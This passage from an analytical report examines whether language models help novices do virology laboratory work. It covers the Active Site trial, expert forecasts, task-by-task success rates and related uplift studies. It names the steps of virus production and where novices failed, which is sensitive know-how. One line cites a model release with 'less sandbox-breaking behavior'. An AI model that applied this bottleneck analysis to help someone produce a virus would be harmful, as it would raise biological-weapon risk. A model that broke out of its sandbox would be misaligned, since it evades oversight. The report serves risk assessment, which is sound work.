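Each arm's count only estimates the true success rate, and an exact binomial interval shows which true rates are compatible with it. For the LLM arm, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which four or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(77, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁷⁷⁻ᵏ = 0.025.

The upper limit is therefore 12.8%. The lower limit, found the same way from the chance of four or more successes, is 1.4%. For the Internet arm, with 5 successes in 76, the interval runs from 2.2% to 14.7%.

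The panel's 27% forecast for the LLM arm is far outside the interval. If the true rate were 27%, about one in a million trials of 77 people would have four or fewer finishers. If it were 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, about one in 280 would. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain why even the best group's forecast for the LLM arm was too high.

The panel's estimate that 12% of the Internet arm would finish is probably too high, but the trial does not refute it. At that rate, five or fewer of 76 participants would finish in about 9% of trials. The result is easily consistent with the superforecasters' estimate of 8% but not with the virologists' 30%, which would produce five or fewer finishers in about one in two million trials.

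These calculations treat the medians as claims about the true rate and do not account for the width of each forecaster's range. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of 100 social-science projects in which forecasters also overestimated treatment effects on average, which makes the direction of the error less surprising.

### Uplift in points and as a ratio

The trial is much less decisive about uplift itself, and the conclusion depends on how uplift is expressed. In percentage points, the panel's medians imply a gain of 15. The trial's 95% interval for the difference between the arms runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes the panel's figure. It also narrowly excludes the 8 points implied by the superforecasters' medians, and it excludes the larger gains that the virologists and the investigators had in mind.

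The panel's median forecasts imply that models multiply success by 2.25. This ratio falls within both the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 and the pooled interval for the core sequence, which ends at 2.35. The forecasts are therefore still possible when expressed as a ratio, although they are refuted in their other form.

This happens because so few people finished. Suppose the true rates were 4% without models and 9% with them, a ratio of 2.25 but a gain of only five percentage points. The Internet arm would do at least as well as it did about 19% of the time, and the LLM arm would do at least as badly as it did about 17% of the time. Both would happen together in only 3% of trials, so a ratio of 2.25 is possible but barely consistent with the data.

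The panel's median forecasts were 12% success without models and 27% with them, but these medians do not establish that a typical respondent expected models to double success. The ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the individual ratios. For example, if one forecaster expected models to raise success from 3% to 27%, a second from 12% to 15%, and a third from 40% to 50%, the medians would also be 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.25. But the forecasters' own ratios would be 9, 1.25 and 1.25, so the median forecaster would expect models to help only a little. Differences have the same problem, since the medians in this example are 15 points apart while the median expected gain is 10 points. A fair score for uplift would need each respondent's pair of answers.

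With that reservation, the virologists' implied ratio of 1.33 is almost identical to the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. The virologists forecast success rates worse than any other group, but they may have had the best idea of how much models help proportionally. Some of this could be luck, since the group was small and the interval is wide. It does show that a single ranking of forecasters would not work for both success rates and proportional uplift.

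In a risk model like Righetti's, the percentage-point gain determines how many more people become capable of the laboratory work. An upper limit of about seven points is well below what the panel expected, but a gain of that size would still add many people in a population of millions. The core tasks are also only part of making a dangerous virus, so the trial's figures would need adjusting before being used in such a model.

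### What the trial could not detect

The trial would have been very likely to detect the jump that the investigators had assumed, but its power was much lower because only 6.6% of the Internet arm finished. The investigators calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. For an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

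With five finishers in the Internet arm, the LLM arm would have needed at least 13 finishers out of 77 for the primary analysis to show a statistically significant benefit. That is an observed success rate of 17%, about 2.6 times the Internet arm's.

A larger trial would need roughly 240 people in each arm to detect the panel's implied ratio of 2.25 from a base of 6.6%, with 90% power and the same one-sided test. It would need about 2,700 in each arm to detect the pooled estimate of 1.32, and a trial that puts thousands of beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks is unlikely. Easier tasks or more time would help more than extra participants, because more of the participants would finish.

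The result rules out the large gain in the success rate that most forecasters expected. It is consistent with anything from slight harm to roughly a doubling, and the pooled estimate, a modest benefit, is in the middle of that range.

The trial also doesn't show how much models help people who aren't novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong group to measure, because AI will make experts dangerous sooner and the gain matters more for them. The argument is reasonable, since an expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, but it doesn't account for the forecasts' errors, because the forecasts were about novices.

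### Forecasts for a repeat

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues showed respondents the results and questioned them again, and 65 of the 77 replied. Most lowered their forecasts for the LLM arm of future trials, and many slightly lowered their estimates of epidemic risk. The median respondent expected 7% of the LLM arm to finish if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

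The forecast for 2026 seems low. If the pooled ratio of 1.32 is right, and the nine finishers reflect the average rate across both arms, then the true success rate was about 6.7% with mid-2025 models and about 5.1% with the internet alone. A forecast of 7% would then assume that a year of better models adds almost nothing. Respondents may have started from the 5.2%, although it rests on four people, and raised it slightly. The panel overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory and could now be underestimating it, as the other panel underestimated models on the VCT.

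There is some evidence that newer models would give better help. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They also found that the models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. More accurate advice would raise the success rate only if bad advice was a major reason participants failed, and a reanalysis of old conversations cannot show whether it was.

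No one seems to have repeated the 2025 Active Site trial by the autumn of 2026. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, still relies on the 2025 trial for its randomized evidence about novices in the laboratory. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, published in November, uses data from the same trial. All measured results on this question therefore concern models that developers have since replaced several times.

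Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. In a personal post on METR's website, Righetti, a co-author, recommends a new trial about every six months. He considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since the first trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. Once a team has recruited participants, adding another model for them to use costs little. Active Site is also considering studies of expert uplift and of AI-directed laboratory automation, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective research fellows.

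Repeating the trial with 77 people per arm would be a weak test of the new forecasts. If the true completion rate in the LLM arm were 7%, between two and ten people in that arm would finish in about 96% of trials. If the rate were 11%, the number would fall in the same range in nearly 80% of trials. A trial of this size could reliably detect only a much larger change. It would probably detect a gain of 15 percentage points, which the panel's original medians for 2025 implied. In his METR post, Righetti gives a gain of that size as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find.

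## Which laboratory steps proved hard

Success in the Active Site trial varied greatly by task. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep human cells alive and growing, which many specialists had thought required a mentor. Fewer than one in five managed the molecular cloning, which depends less on manual skill than on choosing the right materials and checking DNA sequences. The models seem to have helped with the cells but not the cloning, almost the opposite of what the investigators had assumed when they planned the trial.

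### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill prevents beginners from making a virus. Righetti interviewed some who thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a known virus outside her specialty, and others who thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses. He also collected the published arguments.

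Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, argued in a 2014 book that many weapons programmes of the 1980s and 1990s failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, such as how hard to press when crushing cells. Revill and Jefferson wrote in 2014 that newcomers can need weeks to learn to use a pipette, a hand-held tool for measuring small volumes of liquid. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, said in 2022 that she had spent half her doctorate trying to make a single virus from its genetic sequence. Danzig and colleagues suggested in a 2012 report that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed at one genetic procedure because it lacked tacit knowledge, since a skilled researcher in a leading laboratory had needed six months of practice to learn the procedure.

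Kevin Esvelt, a biologist, told the US Congress in 2022 that many scientists, engineers and technicians could already obtain infectious viruses from published genomes. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that someone with fairly common laboratory skills could produce most known viruses. Others who share this view note that much of the evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier is thirty or forty years old. Kits now do in minutes what used to take much longer, and online videos show techniques that older papers only described. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate technical instructions.

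The two sides are partly talking about different people. Esvelt and the National Academies had people with laboratory training in mind, and one could agree with them and still expect a complete beginner to fail. The real dispute is over how long a beginner needs to learn those fairly common skills. RAND's example is weak evidence on that question, because it is a single success and chemical synthesis does not require keeping anything alive. Accurate instructions from a model also don't show that a beginner could follow them.

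The word "tacit" causes further confusion because it can refer to unwritten knowledge or to manual skill. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Its tacit questions have answers that a person could find only by contacting the researchers or knowing people in the field. Every model compared scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Like the VCT, this test shows that models know things specialists rarely write down, but it cannot measure manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices doing biology tasks on computers, suggests that models may be lowering the tacit-knowledge barrier, but leaves open whether this carries over to a physical laboratory. In their September 2026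 review, Chan and colleagues still count limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts.

### What success rates the experts gave

The twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success for a 2024 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Righetti found no other published estimate. The range is too wide to be of much use in a risk model, because it includes both 0.1% and 5% of a population, a fiftyfold difference in the number of people.

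The survey that Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute was more precise because it covered different lengths of effort. Its median estimates for making an influenza virus were 0.8% for three months, 3.5% for six months and 7% for twelve months.

Few attackers would keep trying for a year, so Righetti also estimated how long they would persevere. He used survey answers and histories of past terrorist plots, and compared the results with how quickly people abandon diets and New Year's resolutions. In his estimate, the number of people still trying halves with each doubling of time. Of those who put in at least a month, 32% last three months, 16% last six and 8% last a year. If people who stop before three months all fail, and the rest succeed at the rate for the last of these durations they reached, the overall success rate is

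(0.32 − 0.16) × 0.8% + (0.16 − 0.08) × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 0.97%.

This simplified version of his calculation reproduces his central estimate of about 1% (his range is 0.1% to 4%). More than half of the successes come from the 8% of people who last a year (58% in this version and 63% in his). Most would-be attackers would give up before they had much chance of success, so a model would have to speed up their learning a great deal to change the total. If a model let people reach in three months the success rate that now takes a year, the total would be 0.32 × 7%, or about 2.2%.

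Righetti tried to check the 1% figure against error rates in other skilled work, but those rates were too inconsistent to help much. If novices make a mistake in 8% of routine actions, their chance of doing 100 in a row correctly is 0.02%. If they fail 11% of longer steps, as beginners did in a study of ultrasound examinations, their chance of getting through 14 steps is 20%, about 800 times higher. Both calculations assume that one mistake ruins the whole attempt, but people in a laboratory can often start again.

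### Success task by task

Hong and colleagues measured success on each of the five tasks in the Active Site trial. They had assumed success rates for the three core tasks beforehand, based on pilot simulations.

| Task | Internet arm | LLM arm | Difference in points (95% interval) | Assumed beforehand (Internet / LLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 (77.6%) | 63 of 77 (81.8%) | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | – |
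| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 53% / 58% |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 58.5% / 85.5% |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 42% / 63% |
| RNA quantification | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 8 of 77 (10.4%) | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | – |

Hong and colleagues assumed a 53% success rate for cell culture with the internet alone, which was almost exactly right. They nevertheless describe the actual rate as much higher than anticipated, presumably meaning higher than the common view that people learn cell culture from a mentor would suggest. For cloning and virus production, the assumed Internet-arm rates were more than three times the actual ones.

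The investigators also misjudged where models would help. They assumed models would add 27 points in cloning, 21 in virus production and 5 in cell culture, but the measured differences were −3, 6 and 14. Each difference is uncertain, but the intervals exclude the assumed gains for cloning and virus production.

The evidence that the LLM helped is strongest for cell culture, but it isn't conclusive. The one-sided *P* value was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one low *P* value is weaker evidence. Participants in the LLM arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four.

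The success rates are imperfect measures of step difficulty, partly because the tasks opened at different times. RNA quantification had the lowest success rate in both arms, but participants could not start it until session 23 of 39. They also had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Only 42 people in the Internet arm and 53 in the LLM arm did so, and 21% and 26% of them, respectively, succeeded at virus production. Counting only these people reduces the ratio between the arms' success rates from 1.54 to 1.23, so about half of the LLM arm's proportional advantage in virus production came from its better results in cell culture.

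Cloning was the main obstacle to completing the core sequence in the LLM arm. The trial supplied the DNA for virus production, so people could produce virus without succeeding at cloning. Fourteen people in the LLM arm produced virus, but only four of them also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine who produced virus in the Internet arm. If everyone in the LLM arm had succeeded at cloning, 14 of 77 people (18%) would have completed the sequence instead of four, still well below the 27% that the median forecaster expected.

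### What this means for the dispute

The pipetting test gives the most direct check on a published claim about a single skill. Revill and Jefferson wrote that the skill takes weeks to learn, but half of the Internet arm had passed the accuracy test within about three days. Still, so few people passed at first that the investigators introduced a looser standard on the second day to let participants move on to other tasks, and those who did pass typically needed eight attempts. Righetti cites a study in which 77–90% of first-year science students used a pipette adequately at the first attempt after graduate students had taught them. The standards differed, but the comparison suggests that a teacher mainly saves time. The pipetting test measured only accuracy with a coloured liquid, and experienced scientists probably mean more than that by good technique.

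The cell culture results support a moderate version of each view. Most novices in the Internet arm learned the technique without a mentor, which many people had doubted was possible. But that arm took until about day 45 to reach a 50% success rate, and the LLM arm took until day 31. A lack of hands-on skill therefore held novices back for weeks, and nearly half of the Internet arm never succeeded.

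Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This fits the argument that online video has lowered the barrier, because video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle equipment without contaminating it. But both arms had YouTube, so measuring its contribution would have required a third group without video.

Specialists had also disagreed about which step was hardest. A 2015 World Health Organization working group thought the hardest step would be assembling the DNA fragments, which corresponds roughly to cloning. Most experts consulted for a 2023 report by Carter and colleagues thought people with basic skills could assemble smaller genomes, and expected more difficulty in getting live virus from the finished DNA, which corresponds to virus production. In the Internet arm, 18% of participants succeeded at cloning,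 and 21% of those who qualified for virus production succeeded at it. The two steps therefore look about equally hard, at least in the simplified forms the trial used.

### How far people got

Because so few people completed the later tasks, Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress. They divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the correct ones. The share of participants who reached each step was larger in the LLM arm than in the Internet arm, except at the last step of cloning.

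The LLM arm's leads on 21 of 22 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A few extra people who start a task can therefore put their arm ahead at several later steps. A statistical model that uses only the furthest step each person reached puts the probability that people with language models tended to get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The investigators also preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task. The LLM arm did better on three of these, but in virus production ten people in each arm reached the milestone.

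Most failures in cell culture and cloning came early. In the Internet arm's cell culture task, 49 people got their cells through the first round of growth, and 42 of them finished. In cloning, only 18 of the 76 produced a DNA construct that was correct or nearly so, and 14 of them finished. People who got a procedure to work once could usually complete the task, so help with getting started should be valuable. The models provided some of that help.

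In cloning, however, the LLM arm lost its early lead. Twenty-two of its participants reached the milestone, four more than in the Internet arm, but only 12 completed the task. With numbers this small, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

### Why models helped least with cloning

Hong and colleagues looked for an explanation in participants' conversations with the models. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Cloning required the models to analyse particular DNA sequences and recommend specific fragments and reagents, which they often got wrong. The LLM arm made its first requests for materials sooner than the Internet arm, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

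The difference probably comes from the kind of answer each task requires. Many laboratories culture cells in much the same way, and many texts describe how, so a model can give good advice based on its training data. The cloning task had its own target sequences and list of available fragments, and no text describes which fragments fit together to make those targets. The model has to work that out from long strings of letters, and one wrong letter may make a plausible answer useless. Small error rates also compound. If a request involves ten independent choices and the model gets each right 90% of the time, only 35% of its requests will be entirely correct (0.9¹⁰).

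Mistakes are also easier to notice when growing cells than when choosing fragments. A novice growing cells can see within days whether the cells are dying and ask the model what to do. A novice with a wrong list of fragments has no obvious sign of the error, and may do all the bench work before a sequencing result reveals it. Even then, she has to work out whether the model's choice or her own technique was at fault.

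A small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory is weakly consistent with this explanation. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience three days to put a ready-made piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1.

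One of the five people with only the internet completed the task on the first attempt, compared with three of the five with o1. After a second attempt, three people with only the internet and four with o1 had completed it, and tests confirmed the protein for two and three people respectively. If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur half the time. Experts briefly helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than unaided novices would have achieved. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results.

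In the pilot, nine of the ten participants got the DNA into the bacteria on the first attempt. Eight of the nine failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria and start protein production. Getting DNA into bacteria is also a step in cloning, but the pilot participants received finished DNA and did not have to choose or assemble anything. If most beginners can manage that step, the low success rate for cloning in the Active Site trial probably had more to do with selecting and assembling the fragments.

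An earlier version of the pilot used a model with vision and voice. Its advice to volunteers often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. As with the DNA fragments, the advice was wrong about the specific items in front of the user. Written advice from o1 seemed to solve the problem, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Why the trial cannot test the 1% estimate

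The trial's completion rates of 6.6% and 5.2% are several times higher than Righetti's 1%, which might suggest that experts underestimated novices. The survey's estimate of 0.8% for people who keep going for three months is a better comparison, because Righetti's figure includes everyone who would give up. The trial paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and most of them attended nearly every session.

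Even that comparison fails, because the core tasks were easier than making an influenza virus. Righetti's estimate also assumes a working laboratory, but the trial's inventory contained everything participants needed. The investigators simplified the cloning and had participants make a harmless virus. They also kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to make a virus from DNA they had assembled themselves, and a flaw in one step could not spoil the next.

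Other conditions made the trial harder than the scenario in the survey question. Participants had eight weeks of half-days instead of three months, and they could not study at home or ask anyone for advice. Most did not yet have a degree.

Nobody knows how large these effects are, and specialists disagree about one of the most important. Righetti asked his interviewees how much harder influenza would be than another relatively easy virus. One said that a protocol for a virus like influenza would be ten times more difficult to adopt, while another thought a defective version of the easier virus was a close proxy for influenza. If the tenfold difference also applied to the virus in the trial, the Internet arm's 6.6% would correspond to about 0.7% for influenza, close to the survey's 0.8%. If the trial's virus were instead a close proxy for influenza, the survey's figure would be about eight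 times too low.

The trial is better evidence against the extreme positions. Some of Righetti's interviewees believed that most novices could succeed with online resources, yet about 93% of the Internet arm failed to complete an easier version of the work in eight weeks. More participants would have succeeded in a longer trial, but probably not most of them. But five people with almost no laboratory experience completed all three core tasks without a teacher or a language model, so a lack of hands-on skill does not stop every beginner.

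## Why better models did not yet mean much better novices

Experts predicted that models would reach specialist level later than they did, but overestimated how much such models would help novices. Both mistakes were possible because a model's test score doesn't measure its effect on a user, though many experts seem to have used the score as a guide to the effect. In the 2025 FRI survey, the median expert's estimate of annual epidemic risk was five times higher if a model had matched the top team on the VCT. Respondents to the companion forecast answered at least four months after SecureBio had published o3's score, so they could have corrected their view of the models. Their median forecast for the LLM arm was more than twice that for the Internet arm.

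Researchers have measured the gain from models at several stages between a good test score and a finished series of laboratory tasks.

### Where the gain shrinks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave benchmark questions to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did coding tasks, usually one each and under only one of those two conditions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which participants in the LLM arm of the Active Site trial could also use.

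With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as high (odds ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT questions, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, compared with about 22% for virologists. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But novices had up to 90 minutes per question on most of the tests, while experts had 15 to 30, so some of that lead may come from the extra time.

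Novices were already failing to use some of the models' ability at this stage. On a test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices with models scored higher than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few participants had found some of those questions posted online.

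The gain disappeared on the written task most like a whole project, a virus design exercise in six linked parts that took up to 13 hours. Participants averaged 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had little to add because both groups had received the published paper behind the exercise. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

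The next table extends the comparison to the laboratory. It uses odds ratios because starting success rates range from 5% to 55%, and the success rate on a task that half of people already complete cannot rise fourfold. The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the rest from Hong and colleagues.

| Task for novices | Internet only | With models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 7.1 |
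| All written and coding tasks | about 5% | just over 17% | 4.16 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.7 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.8 |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The largest drop is between written answers and single lab tasks. The two studies used models of the same generation, so newer models in one study cannot explain the drop. But the participants differed. Half of those in the Active Site trial studied a biological science, and they probably needed less help than people with no training in biology.

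The difficulty of laboratory work would not by itself reduce the ratio of success with a model to success without one. Suppose 20% of people can learn what to do from the internet, 60% can learn it with a model, and half of those who learn it can carry it out. Success is then 10% without the model and 30% with it. The gain has fallen from 40 points to 20, but the ratio is still three. For the ratio to fall, either the Internet arm must learn what to do anyway or the model must fail to provide that knowledge. Both seem to have happened. Over eight weeks, most of the Internet arm worked out cell culture from videos and papers, while in cloning the models often recommended the wrong materials.

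The gains also did not compound across tasks. If models multiplied success by 1.31 on each of three independent tasks, they would multiply success on the whole sequence by 2.25, the ratio implied by the panel's medians. A forecaster who judged single tasks well could have reached too high a figure by multiplying, though nobody knows whether any did. The tasks were far from independent, since multiplying the Internet arm's three success rates gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of participants in that arm completed all three. This was partly because nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, and probably also because the same capable people tended to succeed at everything. In the extreme case, where everyone who masters the hardest task also masters the others, a model raises success on the sequence only as much as it raises success on the hardest task.

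### Trials that ended in a written plan

The earliest controlled studies found little benefit from AI, even on written tasks. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), small teams spent up to seven weeks planning an attack. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

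After those null results, Anthropic ran a trial in 2025 that did find uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources, the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Uplift on written plans therefore went from undetectable to large within about a year and a half, which is a reason to expect that a null result in laboratory work could also be short-lived.

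Anthropic has since tested biologists instead of novices. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report published with the model, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons or defence background. They had 16 working hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

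| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

A control group of six biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than the group with Mythos Preview. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and only two participants had fewer than four critical failures. Anthropic adds that a large gap would remain between having even a perfect protocol and being able to carry it out. The apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may not reflect a real difference between the models, because the groups were small and the biologists with Opus 4.5 had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the later groups had three.

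A model can improve considerably without anyone finishing the task, as a simple calculation shows. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, protocols averaging 6.6 failures would avoid all of them about 0.03% of the time, or (1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸. At an average of 4.3 failures, the success rate would be about 0.7%, which is some 27 times higher, but a group of twelve would probably still have no successes. At 1.8, the level Anthropic would consider notable, the rate would be 15%. Real failures are neither independent nor equally likely, but in any task with many ways to fail, the success rate stays near zero through a long run of improvements and can then rise quickly.

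In a second trial, ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, and they saw no clear improvement over earlier models.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) replaced the controlled trial with an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Anthropic paired each of five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, with someone expert in using language models. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise had only five teams and no group working without the model, so it doesn't measure uplift. It does suggest that a trained biologist can get close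 to a specialist's written work in a neighbouring field.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the model card's results from two more 16-hour exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that the submissions would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to save experts a lot of time without yet giving them workable plans.

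In the two exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. These opinions are much weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group would be. In the Active Site trial, participants in the Internet arm became more convinced over the eight weeks that a model would have helped them, but the measured difference between the arms was small.

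Among these studies, only the Active Site trial seems to have recorded expert forecasts beforehand. Anthropic states which result it would consider notable, but that is a threshold for concern, not a prediction. Experts' expectations about uplift on written tasks therefore cannot be scored, even though models have helped novices most on those tasks. An expert panel asked in early 2025 might well have underestimated this uplift.

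### Explanations of the gap

One explanation is that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in technical language. A VCT question also describes the problem clearly, often with a picture, and a novice can pass that description on to the model. At the bench, the novice must first notice that something is wrong and then describe it. This fits the large drop from written questions to laboratory tasks.

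The models seem to have helped more with growing cells than with cloning, which is less manual, even though Hong and colleagues had selected them partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning problems. This counts against the common assumption that what the benchmarks miss is manual skill. A benchmark can fail to predict useful advice even when the advice is purely text.

Another possibility is that novices could not get good answers from the models or could not recognise them. Participants in the LLM arm averaged 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words). Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a model might be able to interpret a photograph of sick cells. Participants' belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth. Hong and colleagues attribute this fall to the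 models rather than to the difficulty of the work, because both arms reported similar effort and frustration.

If poor use were the main problem, heavier users should have done better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse, neither the amount of use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success. But heavier use may still have helped. Its odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, and people who are stuck also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit.

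The evidence on whether novices should rely on a model's answers is mixed. In the written study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and many would have done better to copy the model's answer. In cloning, novices who copied the model took a wrong list of materials into the experiment. Novices would have to know when to trust the model, and they usually don't know enough to tell. Anthropic saw the same thing when it tested Mythos 5.1. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and others carried them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten and doses the model had guessed. Even a doctorate is not always enough, because the biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote protocols that were no better on average than those the model wrote alone.

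Eight weeks may also have been too short. The LLM arm tended to get further and to finish cell culture sooner, so some participants may have run out of time on the later tasks. But a longer trial would not necessarily widen the gap, because it would also give the Internet arm time to catch up, and where models mainly save time, the difference in completion eventually closes. More weeks would probably have shrunk the models' advantage in cell culture, which most people finished. The effect of more time on cloning and virus production, which few finished, is unknown. In the written study, scores with models rose over time on most of the tests while scores without them hardly moved, but those sessions lasted only hours.

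Another possible explanation is that the models were too weak. They were clearly strong enough to help novices with written questions, so they can only have lacked particular abilities, such as working out which DNA fragments fit together. This explanation is more plausible because the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice has become more accurate since the trial, and because critical failures fell from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. METR adds that others can take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial run soon after a release may understate what the model can eventually do.

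The explanation with the most direct support, at least for cloning, is that models gave wrong advice and novices could not recognise it as wrong. Either better models or better-trained users would reduce this problem. It is still unknown how much of the barrier was a lack of hands-on skill, because no trial included novices who had a correct written protocol from the start. Their success rate would show how much perfect advice could achieve. If it were 10%, better text from models could not help much, whereas 60% would mean that most of the barrier was information a future model might supply.

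### Whether novices are the right people to study

The commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that trained people will become dangerous sooner than novices, so trials of novices test the wrong people. Some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's study, biologists appeared to gain more from GPT-4 than students did, although the study could not establish either gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked users for work that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that these users were scientists.

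Several of the experts who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic independently came to think that a model helps most where its user knows least. One of them cautioned that people may not notice a model's mistakes outside their own field, which would make the help seem greater than it is. These observations could both be right if the largest gains go to trained people working outside their specialty, who know enough to question an answer but still have much to learn from it. In the Active Site trial, prior experience of biology made no clear difference to how much models helped with cell culture, but all the participants were beginners, so the trial could hardly have detected larger gains among trained people.

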